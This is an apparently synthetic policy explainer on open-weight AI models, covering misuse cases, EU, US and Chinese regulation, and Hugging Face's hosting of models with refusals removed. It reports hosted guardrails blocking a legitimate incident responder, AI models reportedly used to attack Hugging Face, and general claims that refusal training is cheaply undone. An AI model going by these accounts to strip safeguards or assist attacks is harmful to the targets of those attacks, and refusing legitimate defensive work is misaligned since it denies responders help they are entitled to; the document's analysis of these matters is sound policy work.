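Hugging Face first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' guardrails blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The disclosure doesn't name the models, but the newsletter article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

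Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own computers and used it to reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the company did not send the stolen passwords and other secrets in the log to an outside provider.

Hugging Face didn't yet know whose models had attacked it when it published this account. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models were its own. The guardrails on other companies' products had therefore hindered Hugging Face without restraining its attacker.

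Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. It says it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Special access to hosted models would help approved security teams, though a company might still be reluctant to send its passwords to an outside service during an attack.

The same trade-off applies to guardrails in open-weight models. If Z.ai had trained GLM 5.2 to refuse anything that looked like an attack, Hugging Face might have had to alter the model before using it. A criminal could have altered it too, and would probably have had more time to do so. Broad refusals on cybersecurity in an open model could therefore inconvenience honest users more than attackers. That argument is much weaker for subjects such as making a nerve agent, which few people have a good reason to ask about.

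### Known misuse of open models

Investigators have documented some misuse of open-weight models, mostly in isolated cases. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware that used an open-weight Qwen model to generate commands to run on infected computers. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. The malware reached the model through an online service, so the service's operator could in principle have cut off its access. The operator could not have done this if the attackers had run a copy of the model on their own machines.

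Criminals also sell access to altered models. AISI cites a June 2025 investigation by the security company Cato Networks into a platform offering several "uncensored" models. Buyers don't need powerful computers or knowledge of how to remove guardrails.

In a 2026 case, Anthropic found someone in China using Claude to build software for jamming radar and choosing air-defence targets, including sites in Taiwan. The person also ran another model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic doesn't identify the second model, but it was probably open-weight, since few organisations have a capable model of their own. Banning the Claude account would have left that model running.

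These cases show that attackers have used open models, but not that they needed them. Without an open model, the hackers who targeted Ukraine might have used a hosted one or written the commands themselves.

### The studies that would settle it

The most useful study would be a randomised trial comparing people who use different models. AISI has run a simpler trial, in which non-experts who used leading AI models to plan a laboratory procedure with viruses had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan as a group with only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have. However, the trial didn't separate open models from hosted ones.

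A larger trial could give similar, harmless tasks to four groups. One would have only the internet, one would use a hosted model with its guardrails on, one would use an altered version of a public open model, and one would use an altered version of an open model awaiting release. The difference between the two open-model groups would estimate what the new release adds. Comparing the hosted group with the public open-model group would show whether commercial guardrails still limit people who could download an open model instead.

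Researchers should also repeat OpenAI's worst-case test, giving each model tested the same harmful training. Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to do this for every rival model, but a government institute could do it for a few leading open models each year. It could then measure the lag between open and closed models at their most dangerous, in both biology and cybersecurity.

Laboratory tests can't show whether bans work or how much open models contribute to real attacks. Commercial providers and companies that host open models could compare records, with safeguards for privacy, to see how many banned users reappear elsewhere. For attacks, investigators would need to record which model the attacker used, whether someone had altered it and what the attacker tried first. If most attackers had already got what they wanted from a hosted model, withholding weights would have prevented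 little. The case for stricter limits on open releases would be much stronger if most had turned to an altered open model after repeated refusals from hosted ones.

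## What the law and hosting platforms require

Governments and hosting platforms have had to write their rules without these studies. The European Union's rules are the most detailed. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine those who break it since August 2026. Under the Act, developers of ordinary open models have fewer duties than developers of hosted ones, but for the most powerful models the duties are almost the same.

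### The exemption for open-source models

The Act puts the duties on a model's provider, which usually means whoever develops it and makes it available in the EU under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must keep technical documents for regulators, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers based elsewhere must also appoint a representative in the EU.

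Article 53(2) of the Act waives the first two duties for a model released under a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and information on how to use it are public. Another article waives the requirement to appoint a representative. Neither waiver covers models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers posed by the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

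| Duty | Hosted model, or open weights under a restrictive licence | Model under a qualifying open-source licence | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documents for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
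| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, safety measures, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

The last two "yes" entries in the open-source column are there because people can learn little about a model's training data from its weights. The European Commission gives this reason in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it interprets the Act.

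Below the systemic-risk level, then, the exemption covers paperwork. These rules don't require an ordinary general-purpose model to refuse any request, whether people download it or use it through an API. Open developers and commercial providers that skip refusal training are in the same legal position, at least until someone builds a product with the model.

To qualify for the exemption, an open developer has to publish some information about intended uses. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) requires developers to describe at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities, its limitations and the technical means to build it into a system, including suitable settings for the intended uses where applicable. A developer that uploads the weights with an unedited model card template would fail this condition. The Commission doesn't require a list of unsuitable uses.

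### Which licences and business models qualify

Many open-weight models don't qualify. The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model without paying. The European Commission rules out licences that, for example, allow only research use, set extra terms for products with many users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

On that reading, Mistral Large 4 fails because companies need a commercial licence to offer it as a service. Muse Spark Open probably fails too, because larger businesses need an agreement with Meta before selling access. Meta's Llama licences have a clause for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which closely resembles one of the Commission's examples. Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence has no such restrictions.

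A developer can forbid some dangerous uses and keep the exemption. The Commission accepts specific safety terms if they are proportionate to a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights and don't unfairly target particular groups. A ban on using the model to build chemical weapons should meet that test, but a ban on building competing products would not. The developer may also check who its users are before they download the model, but it can't unfairly discriminate among them, for example by country of origin.

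The Commission also looks at how the developer makes money. A developer can keep the exemption if it sells optional support or a premium version alongside the free model, but not if it offers the model only on its own site and charges a fee or runs paid advertisements there. Collecting personal data in exchange for access counts as payment unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security. A developer that asks for email addresses to send marketing could therefore lose the exemption, while one that checks identities to keep out criminals could keep it.

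### A volunteer group's small model

Suppose a volunteer group trains a model with 2 billion weights on a trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens:

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{12} = 1.2 \times 10^{22}$$

That is about an eighth of the 10²³ operations at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose, so the group would probably have none of the duties in the table.

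If the group later trains a model with 7 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens, the training compute rises to 2.1 × 10²³ floating-point operations and the model probably counts as general-purpose. The duties still depend on whether the group supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving it away. If it does, the group can reduce its duties by using an Apache licence and publishing proper usage information, but it would still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The coordinator of a collaborative project is usually the provider, so the group should find out early whether it has that role.

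### A company's open model above the threshold

If a company publishes the weights of a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the open-source licence no longer reduces the company's obligations. The company has to notify the European Commission. It may argue that the model isn't dangerous enough to belong in this class, but it can't base that argument on guardrails, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk.

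The simplest way to comply is to sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Measure 5.1, the relevant passage for open developers, calls for safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Which measures are appropriate depends on how the company releases and distributes the model.

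This standard is hard for open-weight models to meet. An attacker with a few hundred dollars can defeat ordinary refusals, and no method that independent testers have examined has withstood a determined attacker. But the Code doesn't specify how many fine-tuning steps or how much spending a safeguard should withstand. The same measure suggests filtering the training data and letting vetted users try the model before releasing the weights. It also lists filters on requests and answers, which the company can run on its own service but can't impose on downloaded copies.

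The overall aim is to make the remaining risk acceptable, so a company could comply with weak refusals if it showed that the model was acceptably safe without them. The Code calls for a report comparing the risk with safeguards in place and with the model "fully elicited", meaning that testers have brought out as much of its ability as they can. For an open model, this comparison ought to include a worst-case test, because people who download the model can also bring out its abilities in this way.

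The timetable suits hosted models better than open ones. A company must give the report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, by the time it puts the model on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a short interim report by that deadline and the full one up to 15 business days later, when there may already be thousands of copies of an open model.

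Other parts of the Code fit open releases better. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends once they are public, and it never applies to a model less capable than one that people can already download. Small companies can write less detailed reports. Every signatory also has to describe the conditions that would invalidate its case for releasing the model, and update the report if any of them arise.

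The experts who led the drafting of the Code assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warn that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years, many of them far from the frontier, and want the Commission to raise it or use other criteria. Otherwise, a laboratory with 80 staff might have to do work designed for OpenAI and Google.

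Signing the Code is optional. Mistral signed and Meta declined in July 2025. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, and the Commission expects them to explain how they do so, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

### A firm that fine-tunes the model

An insurance firm that downloads that company's model and trains it further on old claims becomes the provider of a new model only if the training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the extra training took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

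The firm would need a very large amount of computation to reach that threshold. If the original model has 100 billion weights and took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly one seventeen-thousandth as many. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model of this class is a third of 10²⁵, which is still thousands of times more than the fine-tuning used. The Commission accepts that few modifiers may cross the threshold today but expects the number to grow.

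A firm that crossed the threshold would need to document only its own changes and the data it added. Because the original model carried systemic risk, the firm would also have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new version's risks.

The computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its guardrails have changed. Someone can remove a model's refusals in minutes, with a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the insurer's project. Under the one-third test, that person isn't a provider and has none of a provider's duties. But the Commission calls the test only an indication of whether a modification has significantly changed the model's systemic risk. It could reasonably argue that removing a frontier model's refusals does so. Until it makes that argument in an actual case, someone who strips a model's guardrails can cite the one-third test to argue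 that they aren't a provider.

### Intimate images

From 2 December 2026 the EU also prohibits AI systems for making intimate images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban applies even to systems released under open-source licences, which the AI Act normally exempts.

It is harder to decide what counts as a system. A file of weights is a model, and it becomes part of a system when someone adds an interface or other software. The ban clearly applies to an app that undresses people in photographs, even a free one. It applies less clearly when someone uploads a small file of weights that enables a general image generator to draw a particular actress, and leaves others to combine the two.

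That second kind of case is common. 404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people* describes a large collection of such files. The app problem also occurs in "Spaces", apps that run on Hugging Face. In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics reported that nearly three quarters of the requests it examined in the biggest Spaces were sexual (MLex, 2026). Of those, 83% sought to sexualise a person, and 95% targeted women. Hugging Face can shut a Space down or require a filter, just as a commercial provider could.

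### Liability for defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The person must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the volunteer group should not be liable under it. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its cloud service probably isn't exempt, since the release is part of its business. If a toy maker puts the volunteers' model into a talking doll and a defect in the model causes the doll to hurt a child, the toy maker may have to pay even though it got the model for free, and the volunteers won't.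 A company that substantially modifies a product and resells it can also become liable as a manufacturer.

This is close to Buytaert's principle that responsibility follows control, except that manufacturers can't contract out of liability to the injured person. Apache 2.0 and most other open licences supply software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for damage, but that wording won't defeat a claim under the directive.

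A developer also can't rely entirely on its model card. Courts will consider instructions and warnings when they decide what safety people could expect, but a warning alone doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer that knows its model gives dangerous medical advice can't fix this by writing "not for medical use" if people will predictably ask it for medical advice anyway.

The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It wouldn't help the travel agency whose refund assistant paid a fraudster, because the agency is a business and lost only money. It might help the family of a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm. If someone had removed the chatbot's refusals first, a court would have to decide whether the original was defective because its guardrails were so easy to remove, and nobody yet knows how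 courts will rule on that.

### California, New York and other states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when releasing it. The report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Releasing a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so the requirement applies equally to open weights and to models offered through an API.

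Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments and report serious incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased" weights, a wording that allows the developer to release them later. The law doesn't require any particular guardrail, or that guardrails survive fine-tuning.

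SB 53 also contains a limited version of the marginal-risk argument. A developer can disregard the risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if the source isn't another AI model of this general kind. It could cite a textbook but not another model such as Kimi K3, which is the comparison open developers most often make.

A firm that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model normally has no duties under SB 53, because those duties depend on how much computing power the firm itself used. For the same reason, the law doesn't cover someone who removes a model's refusals, so California has the same gap as the EU.

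New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, including in having no exemption for open weights, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Whether another state's measure, such as Illinois's SB 315, applies to open models depends more on its definitions than on any reference to open source. Such a measure covers open developers if publishing weights counts as deploying a model, and it covers people who modify models only if a small amount of extra training is enough to meet the definition of a developer.

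These laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for proposals for a national standard to replace them.

### Washington's changing concerns

The federal government has never required open developers to add guardrails. In a July 2024 report, the NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights and build the ability to act on them, but not restrict open weights for now. An export rule issued in January 2025 was meant to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, and in July its AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open models.

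Officials' attention has since moved from open weights in general to Chinese models and altered ones. According to NPR, House members attended a demonstration in late April 2026 of models altered so that they don't refuse requests. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available they were. The demonstration didn't lead to a law against making or sharing such models.

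The White House's voluntary reviews of advanced models exempt open ones. The administration has weighed making American companies disclose when they use Chinese models, and in November it limited remote access to advanced American chips. These two measures would affect Chinese developers but not American ones, which suits a government that wants American open models to win. They also have little to do with guardrails, and wouldn't cover an American company that published a strong model with no refusals at all.

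The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including those generated by AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty doesn't extend to the models that made the images.

### China's rules for open developers

Most of the relevant Chinese rules apply to services. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer it to the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop it without doing so. The measures therefore apply to a company that builds a public chatbot on published weights, but largely not to a laboratory that only publishes the weights.

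If the chatbot could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. If the model produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the problem (by retraining the model, for example) and report it to the authorities. Illegal content includes political material that would be lawful in Europe or the US. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content.

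Developers such as Alibaba and Z.ai also run services in China, so their hosted products must meet these rules, but the rules don't apply to weights used abroad. An American company that downloads a Chinese model gets whatever refusals the developer trained into it, but not the monitoring that the developer must do in China. China's law thus resembles the view that deployers are mainly responsible, although the Chinese government wants to control political speech as well as ensure safety.

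### What Hugging Face forbids

Laws leave many altered models unregulated, so the rules of hosting platforms matter more. Under the AI Act, a platform isn't the provider of models that other people upload. The European Commission gives this case as an example and says the provider's duties stay with the uploader. Platforms do have general duties under EU law to deal with notices of illegal content.

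Hugging Face's policy goes beyond what the law requires. It prohibits content that is designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, or that attempts to "generate malicious code", according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The company can remove files and suspend accounts. One clause requires uploaders to take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that a model will produce child abuse or pro-terror material, though ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* suggests it may apply only to users in Australia.

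Hugging Face also has milder options. One of its older pages mentions making a risky model less visible, asking the uploader to make it private, and requiring people to request access. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that anyone can report a model, which opens a public discussion. This is admirably open and gives the uploader a chance to reply, but if the model really is dangerous, the discussion may also draw attention to it.

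Gorwa and Veale (2023) found that platforms were already relying on licences, access limits and automated moderation, and judged these measures important but limited. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes in *Hugging Face* that a partner company scans models for malicious code. This scan protects the person who downloads the file, but it doesn't show whether the model will write malicious code for use against somebody else.

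### How it applies the policy

On 11 November 2026 the news site Transformer published an investigation into models that could help with cyberattacks. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) writes that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their guardrails removed, and that many remain. He questions how the company is following its own policy. This question has become more pressing since Nvidia bought Hugging Face.

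The company did take down one model in early October, an altered version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that the uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. But the same uploader's other altered models stayed up, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the investigation. They included another version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A version from someone else came with the claim that it had produced ransomware and programs that record keystrokes.

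Whether a model breaks the hosting platform's policy may depend on how its uploader describes it. A model advertised for attacks is plainly "designed" to gain unauthorised access. A model that answers every request could be meant for attacks, security research or fiction, and the policy doesn't mention removed refusals. An uploader can therefore avoid trouble by deleting a sentence from the model card, so stated uses mostly restrict uploaders who openly state a prohibited one.

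It is harder to see why the third model was still available. If its uploader's claims are true, it generates malicious code, which breaks the policy as written. Hugging Face may not have noticed it among millions of others, or may have thought it useful for defence.

The experts quoted in the investigation disagree about what Hugging Face should do. Alan Woodward, a security specialist, sees clear risks in giving such models away and thinks the company should discuss its hosting policy, but he accepts that the models help professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doesn't think the benefits justify the risk. The researcher Andrew Arditi wants a middle way that lets people customise models without removing nearly every safeguard.

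A practical policy could be based on models' behaviour as well as their labels. Hugging Face can't test every upload, but it could test altered copies of the few most capable models, where the danger is greatest, and require identity checks to download any that help with serious attacks. Security researchers could still get them, but the checks would burden amateurs and people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

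Hugging Face is wary of restricting contributors. Its head of public policy, Irene Solaiman, says in Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* that the company is necessarily permissive towards them. After a series of break-ins at AI platforms, she worries that platforms will have to limit who can take part, just when open models have won wide public support. For example, they could let only verified members publish, which would make work harder for independent researchers.

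### What removal can achieve

Removal works best when it is quick. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, announced a ban on models of real people. It gave uploaders short notice before it deleted the models, which was fair to them but also gave everyone time to make copies. Users organised to save the files and put them on Hugging Face. More than a week after 404 Media reported this, the models were still there, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

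An altered language model is even easier to replace, because nobody needs to have kept a copy. As long as the original is available, someone can remove its refusals again. To prevent this entirely, Hugging Face would have to take down GLM-5.3 itself, which would also remove it for people who use it honestly.

Removing the altered copies still deters casual users, who no longer find them in the site's search results, and cuts off services that download the model automatically. The public loses very little when the model was made for attacks or for sexual images of real people. But a platform overstates the effect of removal if it presents it as protection against skilled criminals.

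The Civitai case suggests that pressure on hosting companies can achieve more than pressure on uploaders. Payment companies got the entire site to change its policy, which licences and model cards had not done. The models then moved to a more permissive site, so the effect would have been much greater if both sites had adopted the same rule.

### Reaching a developer abroad

A law can apply to a foreign developer even when regulators have little power to enforce it. The EU's AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, which can include making it available for download there. The European Commission can demand information, order safety measures or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers matter to Alibaba, which does business in Europe, but a small laboratory in Shenzhen with no European customers or bank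 accounts could ignore the Commission's demands.

The representative is supposed to give regulators a contact inside the EU. But developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk level do not have to appoint one, so the Commission has no local contact for many of the foreign developers it would find hardest to reach.

Regulators can more easily act against companies that operate in their jurisdiction, such as the European business that uses the model, the cloud company that runs it or the platform that distributes it.

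Developers can also try to keep their models out of the EU. Meta, for example, has withheld the licence for the image-reading versions of some Llama models from people and companies based there. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and a business there builds the model into a product anyway, the European Commission considers that business the model's provider. The business could then have to publish a summary of training data it has never seen.
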